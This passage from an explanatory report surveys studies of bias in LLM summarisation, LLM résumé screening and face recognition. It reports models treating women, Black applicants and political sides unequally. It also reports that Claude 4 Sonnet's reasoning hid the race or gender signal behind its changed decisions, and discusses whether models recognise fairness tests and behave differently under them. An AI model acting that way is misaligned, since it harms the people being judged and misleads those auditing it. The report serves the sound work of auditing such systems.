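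Gemma produced this gap mostly by leaving out women's conditions rather than by inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records, and found only 18 cases across the four models. Gemma may have left out women's conditions partly because it often opened a woman's summary with a sentence about what "the text" describes, which used up space. But the gap in sentiment did not vary detectably with the length limit, so lack of space is unlikely to be the full explanation.

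Because the models' output is partly random, even two summaries of an identical record would differ. The paired examples therefore only illustrate the pattern, and the totals provide the evidence for it. The result for health themes is probably less certain than reported, because the comparison treats every word as a separate observation, although the six summaries of each record share much of their content. The word-level results are more reliable. Rickman also got similar results for Gemma and Llama 3 from about 400 artificial case notes. Errors in the gender swapping probably did not cause the differences, since Llama 3 summarised the same pairs without a detectable difference.

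Statistical significance is also an imperfect guide to harm. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in one pair of summaries, it added that the woman kept making unwise decisions about her care and added nothing similar for the man. A single sentence like that could influence a social worker.

Rickman tested Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 2024, but no later versions such as Gemma 3. It is also unclear which models councils use. The study did not measure any effect on care, since no social worker made a decision using the summaries. The study is strong evidence that one model described identical needs differently, and a good reason to check the models now in use.

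### Rival standards for a fair summary

Rickman's standard is equal treatment of identical cases, so swapping the gender should leave the summary unchanged. The summariser in the allergy example meets this standard because it would have dropped the palpitations whoever had reported them. But it still left out a problem that only women had, so a matched-input test can miss a harmful omission.

People who summarise opinions therefore often use standards based on shares. Dash and colleagues consider both equal and proportional representation. With 60 men and 40 women, equal representation gives women's comments half of the summary, and proportional representation gives them 40%. Zhang and colleagues use the proportional standard with some tolerance, and count a summary as unfair if, for any group:

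*share of the summary < 0.8 × share of the source*

Women's comments would therefore need to make up at least 32% of the summary. By this rule, 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, and summaries written by people often failed too. The rule is strict for these reviews because the groups are the five star ratings, and a summary fails if it falls short on any one of them.

Neither kind of share would guarantee that the summary mentions the palpitations. A summary could fill the women's 40% with comments about relief from sneezing, because the quota doesn't determine which of the women's comments the summariser picks. For news, *NeuS* (2022) proposed another standard, a neutral summary of articles from different sides. Neutrality can conflict with accuracy, since a neutral summary of an angry editorial misrepresents its tone.

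The right standard depends on the summary's purpose. Equal treatment of identical cases suits care records, where each summary concerns one person. Proportional shares are a sensible default for product reviews or public consultations, but the summary should still include a serious complaint even if it is rare. Equal shares suit a debate with two main sides, though they could give a fringe opinion as much space as a common one.

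Developers cannot use the usual quality scores to check whether a summary meets their preferred standard. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) points out that scores such as ROUGE measure how closely a summary matches one written by a person, and the person's summary may also be unfair.

### Bias that was already in the source

A summary that mentions men more often than women may simply reflect an article about men. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) showed that this can make an unbiased program look biased. In two standard collections of news articles, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. A program that picks three sentences at random cannot favour either gender, but when they compared its output with an equal split, it scored 0.15 on one collection and 0.24 on the other, where zero means no bias.

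They also wrote a deliberately sexist program, which chose sentences with male words from articles about sport and sentences with female words from articles about family. On the first collection it scored 0.02, the best result of the four programs they compared. Measuring against the mix of gendered words in the source corrected the random program's scores to 0.02 and 0.00. But the sexist program still scored as fairer (0.10) than a program that ignored gender and took more sentences from sports articles (0.14).

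To control the source text, Steen and Markert took 683 news reports and randomly gave half of the people in each one male names and pronouns and the other half female ones, making 20 versions of every report. Seven models, the newest being Llama 2 from 2023, then summarised the reports. A person's gender had no detectable influence on whether the summary mentioned them. To check that their measure worked, Steen and Markert told one model to focus on women, and the measure detected the change.

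The models did show bias in what they made up. Among people who appeared in a summary but not in the source article, 81% to 94% of those whose gender could be inferred were men. Many were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. One version of BART also described appointees 23 times as the "first woman" or "first female" in a post, and only once as the "first man".

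The lack of bias in selection may not carry over to harder tasks. News reports usually put the main facts first, so a summariser can do well by copying the opening. Steen and Markert warn that bias may be more likely when a model has to choose among several documents.

### Political news

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 freely available models sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier estimated the political leaning of the summaries. Each leaning should have received about a third, but the centre got 4% to 22%. The right's share ranged from 38% to 66%, though some of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models favoured the left.

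A slant in the pretraining text could contribute to this. So could the measurement method, because a classifier that seldom recognises centrist writing would undercount it even in a fair summary. The labels also add noise because they describe outlets, not individual articles.

Larger models were not reliably fairer. The table shows a medium-sized model and the largest one from each family, using sets of articles that were not always balanced. Numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters, and lower scores are fairer:

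| Model | Gap between the most and least represented leaning | Distance from the mix in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.578 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.590 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.470 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 |

The largest Qwen model had the second-smallest gap of all 13 models, so it looks like one of the fairest if fairness means equal shares. It also had the greatest distance from the source, which makes it look the least fair if fairness means proportional shares. The two scores use the classifier in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the contrast. Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models, but these figures better support the weaker conclusion that size is a poor guide to fairness.

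Summaries of a single article seem less of a problem. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen summarise 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries leaned further right than GPT's, but by only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

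Current summarisation products tend to reduce political slant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected summaries of 13,777 American articles from the tools built into the Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a more neutral summary, and about 95% of neutral articles stayed neutral.

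The tools softened some opinions more often than others. They toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were 35% and 33%. Edge had the widest difference, at 53% and 24% for Republicans. However, the articles were not matched, and after reading a sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that writers may express favourable and hostile views of Republicans in different ways. Swapping the politicians' names within each article would help to separate the effect of party from the effect of wording. Steen and Markert report that Zhou and Tan did this with Biden and Trump in 2023 and found that the summaries changed, though the models they tested are now old.

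### Speakers who vanish from a debate

A summary of a parliamentary debate has to convey who said what, but common quality scores check this poorly. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives a toy example in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul objects. A summary that swapped their opinions scored 0.72 on a widely used measure, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62.

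Their alternative is to have a separate model read only the summary and list what it attributes to each speaker, and then to compare the list with the original speech. On this measure, the paraphrase scored higher than the swapped version (0.56 against 0.50). Three human experts judged 96% of a sample of the lists to be accurate.

The team applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, summarised by five recent models. The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two of Anthropic's Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B, favoured the last speakers and omitted many in the middle. The effect was weakest in GPT-5.

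The models also summarised speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations. The models may not be the only cause, because Parliament's translators often worked through a third language, which could have lost some of the content, and the software that compares texts is less reliable for these languages.

The Claude summaries preserved more of what left-of-centre speakers said than of what others said. The gap came mainly from omission, and there was little sign that the models distorted the other speakers' views. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for speaking order, but the parties gave different speeches, and some may have been easier to condense. Attributing the same speech to different parties would directly test whether the party label affects the summary.

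### Life stories

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book. Three small models summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, once with no added information and once with a sentence stating the person's race and gender.

When the sentence described a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth. One version of Llama listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Most differences in the study were small, and Subbiah and colleagues think some of the models may still be good enough for practical use.

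Three psychology students who knew the interviews well also rated summaries of eight of them. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They found more gender stereotypes about men than about women. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight interviews, but some individual errors were serious. One summary turned a Black interviewee's account of having few good experiences with white people as a child into "hatred for white people". Another left out a woman's detailed account of childhood sexual abuse, perhaps because safety training had taught the model to avoid the subject.

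### Which remedies worked

Asking a model to be fair has little effect. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, the share of GPT-3.5's summaries that they counted as unfair fell from 51.1% to 47.5%. Telling models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias against the middle of a parliamentary debate.

Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of instruction for summarising political news. Step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement, but the instructions made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. None of the instructions did much to preserve the articles' attitudes towards those people and organisations. Having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries helped Llama on one measure, made Gemma worse on most and hardly changed Qwen.

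Cunningham and colleagues got better results by having each model first summarise every speech separately, under headings such as "position" and "proposal", and then combine the summaries. This greatly reduced the bias against speakers in the middle of the input, but differences between languages and parties remained. It also revealed that Phi-4 favoured left-of-centre speakers, a preference that had been hidden because the model left out too many people.

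Dash and colleagues had used a similar idea for tweets, summarising each group's tweets separately before combining the summaries. They also tried quotas during selection and adjusting the ranking afterwards. All three methods met their chosen standard of representation with little loss of quality. But the methods require a label for each writer's group, and because they select whole tweets, they cannot correct how a language model words a summary.

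Using a different model was the most effective way to reduce differences in wording in any of these studies. On Rickman's records, replacing Gemma with Llama 3 would have eliminated every significant difference between the summaries for women and men. Rickman has published the code, so a council or its supplier could run the same test on its own records before choosing a model.

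## Matched-application experiments on ranking job candidates

Economists sent employers matched job applications long before anyone tested language models with them, so hiring is one of the few tasks in which researchers can compare models with people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under typically white or typically Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, at a rate of about 9.7% against 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Their abstract puts the gap in favour of white names at 2.1 percentage points, although *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6.

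### How software puts applicants in order

An *embedding model* does for whole documents what word vectors do for words, so texts with related content get similar lists of numbers. To rank applicants, the software computes such a list, *v*, for the job description *d* and for every résumé *r*, scales each list to length 1, and sorts the résumés by:

*similarity(r, d) = v(r) · v(d)*

The name on a résumé is part of the text, so changing it alters the résumé's vector, *v(r)*, slightly. That can be enough to move an applicant past others with nearly the same similarity score, which matters because readers' attention drops steeply down a list.

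A recruiter can instead give a chat model written instructions to score each résumé, accept or reject each one, or rank several. A yes-or-no answer hides any change in the model's assessment that does not cross the threshold for acceptance. Ranking can place one of two equal applicants above the other because of a tiny preference. Developers also post-train chat models to avoid discriminatory answers, whereas they train embedding models mainly to match related texts.

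### Embedding models and white names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names on each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They then selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and checked whether the selection represented each group proportionally.

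The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured male names in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. The paper describes 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, but 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number, so the figures for race must be based on a different total. Black men did worst, losing to white men in all 27 tests, whereas white women beat Black women in 48.1% and lost in 25.9%.

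These percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. With more than three million comparisons, even a small gap can be significant. The three models are also closely related, since all are built on the open model Mistral 7B and one is a further-trained version of another.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of names. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the pattern reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may simply favour familiar names. But white names as rare as the Black ones include Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race either. The cause makes no difference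 to an applicant called Latisha who loses out, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the model.

### Chat models and the reversal

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested only OpenAI's GPT in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. In 2025 they extended the experiment to five chat models (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev). They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and asked each model to score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

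GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.223 points higher, and Black men 0.303 points lower. Even gaps this small can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to any threshold. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, the model's bias would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4.

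A test that compares applicants only by race can easily miss a disparity. With equal numbers of men and women, the average Black applicant would score only 0.07 points below the average white applicant, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their video interviews. They changed names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, then asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had also reported "reverse bias and overdebiasing" in résumé scores, using their gender-bias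 benchmark *JobFair*.

Gao and colleagues set out to copy the experiment of Kline and colleagues with models in place of employers. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically white or a typically Black name. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

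*gap = (pairs where only the white name got a "yes" − pairs where only the Black name did) / all pairs*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. That is about as large as the gap among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of these results disappear after a correction for testing many models, and four showed no clear gap. The largest reversal was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The table shows the models for which the paper's text gives both gaps, with negative numbers favouring Black names or women:

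| Model | Gap by race (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

There is good evidence that newer models rarely favour white names in this kind of test. The evidence that older models favoured them is much weaker, because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, on which other researchers got different results. An and colleagues found that it favoured women, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured both women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two more studies that screened résumés with the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

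Gao and colleagues also report the race gap for men and women combined, so a model could appear neutral in their results while penalising Black men and favouring Black women, the pattern An and colleagues found.

### No detectable gap, but an effect of position

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the way models are asked to assess applicants could explain such conflicts. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by giving five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications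 in groups of four, with ties allowed.

The team planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, four groups and three ways of asking. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale, which was just significant before the correction. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap above about half a percentage point. Seven of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer models were larger than that.

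Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered the larger ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. After seeing the first results, they collected another 12,000 ranked applications for hiring. These rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. The lending and triage ranking tests were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size reported for aid.

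Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, nearly twice the largest effect of any group, though the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. *Fragile preferences* also found that position generally affected comparisons of résumés more than gender or individual names did. Still, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, although the researchers had picked names without obvious racial or ethnic associations.

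A preference for applications listed early becomes a disparity between groups if the software lists applications in order of arrival and one group tends to apply later. If the software shuffles the applications, the effect of position is random and need not harm any group.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Post-training is the most popular explanation for the reversal. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first taught models to stop favouring white names, overshot, and then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with gaps of 2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. However, successive models also differ in size and training data. A good test would compare the same model before and after post-training, but none of these experiments did so.

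Wilson and Caliskan ranked candidates with embedding models, which had not gone through the same post-training as commercial chatbots. This may explain why their results differ so much from the later ones. But they also used different names, résumés and measures, and none of these studies ran both kinds of model on the same applications, so this explanation is also untested. Vohra and Ravikiran directly compared asking chat models to rate, decide on and rank candidates, and found no sign that the choice of task reverses the result.

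The content of the prompt can affect how much bias a model shows. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% in interview rates. In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2% to 11%. All these gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones, and similar but generally smaller gaps favoured women over men.

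Deleting the talk of diversity from Meta's page made little difference to the gap. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed it, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of them.

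Karvonen and Marks also edited the open models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's internal activity, which is a list of numbers, over texts about white applicants and again over texts about Black applicants. The difference between the averages gave a direction *u*, and the midpoint between them along that direction a value *b*. During screening, they replaced every list *v* with:

*v′ = v − (v · u − b) u*

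This moves each applicant to the midpoint between the groups and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the models' internal signals of race and gender caused the gaps. A company that rents a closed model cannot make such edits, but the model's developer could.

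These results limit what Vohra and Ravikiran's finding can show, because their prompts contained a short instruction and an application, with no details about the employer. Newer models may have improved, or they may show a gap with more realistic prompts. Testing them on the longer prompts would help to settle this.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Words such as "competitive" in the advertisement lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The experiment labelled each candidate's gender or race explicitly, which a résumé seldom does, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

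A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those fairness tests just as often. The models may therefore have tied the applications because the content was identical, rather than to hide a preference.

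The team could hide the test's purpose by giving the four applicants résumés of different quality and balancing the names across many sets. The models then labelled only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. They never did so when they saw one application at a time, as in Gao and colleagues' study, so recognising the test is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. It remains unclear whether recognising a hiring test changes a model's decisions.

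Even a careful experiment can create a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. A flaw in how they assigned names for this part of the study had given Black names weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### Signals other than names

Many details of a résumé can reveal a candidate's social group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Differences in the colleges' prestige could also contribute to this gap. But race probably explains much of it, because editing the models to remove their signal of race also shrank the gap.

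Ordinary wording can also signal gender, and it is harder to remove. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes evidence that human employers also infer gender from such clues, and that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

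Wording can change a decision even when it reveals nothing about the applicant's group. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes an experiment that reworded résumés without changing the competence they described. The language models reversed their decisions far more often than two simple keyword-matching programs, which did so in 4.0% and 5.2% of cases. Models that were good at identifying competent applicants did not always make stable decisions. This sensitivity could disadvantage people who write in a second language or can't afford help with a résumé, though the experiment did not compare such groups.

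### Text written by a model

Many applicants now get that help from a language model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined what happens when the employer uses one too. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then saw the human summary and its own, and chose the stronger one. Xu and colleagues measured the preference as:

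*P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human one)*

After adjustments for length, style and other measurable features of the text, the larger models' preference for their own summaries was 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means it picked its own summary about 91% of the time. Eighteen human annotators also judged a sample. All three models tested against their judgements consistently chose their own summaries, even where the annotators considered the human summary better.

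"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for this bias. Models preferred their own text to another model's much less consistently, and GPT-4o usually chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own. A general preference for the polished style of language models would explain these results at least as well as an ability to recognise their own writing.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the team simulated a competition for four interviews. Each pool had five candidates, with a human-written and a model-written version of each candidate's résumé. Without a preference, two of each version would be shortlisted. Averaged over three models, the model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. This advantage would create a social disparity if some groups had less access to these tools. The team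 considers unequal access possible but did not measure it.

Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the preference from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B. Taking a majority vote between each model and two tiny ones reduced it further, to 30% and 23%. But replacing the tiny models with coin tosses would also have halved any preference, including the preference for better candidates, because the two tosses would outvote the main model a quarter of the time. An employer should therefore check the combined vote's accuracy before using it.

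### Whether the rankings identify better candidates

A ranking can treat every group alike and still fail to pick the better candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick the better candidate when there is a clear answer. The researchers listed the qualifications in real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met every requirement in each. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three that the advertisement described as desirable, so the candidate with all of the other's qualifications plus extra ones should rank higher.

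For other pairs, they reworded one résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender to each version. Here a model should decline to choose. The table shows how often models gave the right answer, using résumés written by Claude for the unequal pairs and applications for software engineering jobs for the equal ones:

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Equal qualifications |
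|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |

The stronger models did well when one candidate was much better than the other. Most models' errors on unequal pairs came from declining to choose, which is less harmful than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the case. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as nearly two-thirds of its errors were wrong choices. This small model also had the largest reversal in the study by Gao and colleagues, which is a reason not to generalise from it to better models.

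Castleman and colleagues also forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates. The models generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5's choices differed negligibly between groups. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group at similar rates. These models therefore seem to use race and gender mainly as tie-breakers. That could still affect many people, because popular jobs attract many applicants with similar qualifications.

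Real hiring is harder than this test. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the team used anonymised real résumés from Reddit. The test also assumes that the advertisement lists the right qualifications, so a model that passes can follow the list but may still be poor at predicting who will do the job well.

### Why equal treatment of names does not clear a tool

Software that never sees names, like the tool that penalised career breaks, can pass a test that changes only names and still disadvantage women. Even when Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Models could still infer race and gender from what remained.

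A test also covers only the version and settings that the researchers used. The employer may add a description of its culture, ask for the top 10% of applicants or switch to a newer model, and any of these could change the result. Small gaps also matter when there are many applicants. For shortlisting, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out only gaps larger than about half a percentage point, and a gap of that size amounts to 5,000 people in every million applicants from the affected group.

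The model is also only one part of the hiring process, alongside other filters and the recruiters. People who sue over a hiring product, such as the applicants who sued the software company Workday, complain about what happened to real candidates. To investigate their complaints, an auditor needs the tool's selection rate for each group and a good measure of which candidates were suitable.

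## Error rates on real faces

Researchers who test face recognition can count errors against a nearly objective record, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Errors in hiring are harder to count, since nobody can say for certain which rejected applicants would have done a job well. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain have measured face recognition errors on a large scale.

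### From two photographs to a match

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that a face recogniser first locates the face in a photograph. A neural network then converts the face into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that relates to the person's identity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train such a network by showing it many pairs of photographs. The training program adjusts the network to make the feature vectors more alike if both photographs show the same person, and less alike if they show different people. The network learns a general way of describing faces, so it can also compare people who were not in its training data.

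To compare two photographs, the software computes a similarity score from the list of numbers that represents each one. Developers can use the same calculation that ranks résumés against a job description. The software declares a match if the score reaches the threshold. Each developer has its own scale, with some scores running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that these scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the two photographs have an 80% chance of showing the same person.

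### Why one threshold can give unequal false matches

Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in both group A and group B, with the same spread, but the average score is one standard deviation higher in B. A threshold that lies 4 standard deviations above A's average then lies only 3 above B's. The false match rate is the area under the curve beyond the threshold:

- Group A: P(*Z* > 4) ≈ 0.000032, or about 3 in 100,000
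- Group B: P(*Z* > 3) ≈ 0.00135, or about 135 in 100,000

The rate for B is about 43 times as high, although the two curves largely overlap. The ratio also depends on where the operator puts the threshold:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above A's average | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 43 |
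| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0032% | 110 |

A stricter threshold therefore reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially this far from the average, so these ratios are only illustrative.

Setting B's threshold one standard deviation higher would equalise the false match rates, but NIST notes that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. If B's scores are also higher for two photographs of the same person, the single threshold gives B fewer misses as well as more false matches. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that reset the threshold until every group has the same false match rate and then compare only the misses. A real system would not do this, and the method hides the larger disparity, which is in false matches.

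### How a database multiplies the problem

A search of a database gives the software many chances to make a false match. If it compares the photograph with one entry after another, the false positive identification rate for a person from group *i* is, in NIST's formula:

*FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ*

Here *nⱼ* is the number of people from group *j* in the database, and *FMRᵢⱼ* is the false match rate between someone from group *i* and someone from group *j*. False matches occur mostly within a group, so the number of people from the searched person's own group matters most. In the example, a search against 100 people from the same group returns a false candidate 0.3% of the time in A and 13% of the time in B. With 1,000 people, the rates are 3% and 74%, and with 10,000 they are 27% and almost 100%. The ratio between the two rates shrinks only because B's rate cannot exceed 100%.

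The mix of people in the database can also create or hide a gap. NIST's current test uses a database of about 350,000 people, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST highlights cases in which the false positive identification rate, compared with that for Eastern European women, was about 200 times as high for East Asian women and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer than half as many West African women, so the number of chances for a false match also differs. Dividing each rate by the number of women in that group reduces the first gap to about 60-fold and increases the second to about 50-fold. This correction is rough because it assumes that the software compares entries one by one and that false matches stay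 within a group. NIST also highlights a case in which the rate was at most three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

Public concern about face recognition owes much to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about dark-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Grother and colleagues point out that many people then cited the study as evidence about identification, which it had not tested. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into categories it learned in training, whereas a recogniser compares two photographs and does not need to classify gender. A recogniser could correctly match two photographs of a woman even if a classifier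 got her gender wrong in both.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification in 2018, using Amazon's Rekognition. It reported that the software had matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs of other people, and that a disproportionate share of the false matches were people of colour. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and suggested that the mix of people in the ACLU's database had caused the disparity. Both objections are reasonable, since either factor can change the result a great deal, but so is the ACLU's answer that a customer may well leave the default unchanged.

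NIST's 2019 study was far larger. Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from American police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Most of these datasets recorded country of birth but not race, so the team used country of birth as a rough substitute, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

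False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had higher rates than men, though this gap was smaller than the racial one, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. False negative rates varied much less, mostly by factors below 3.

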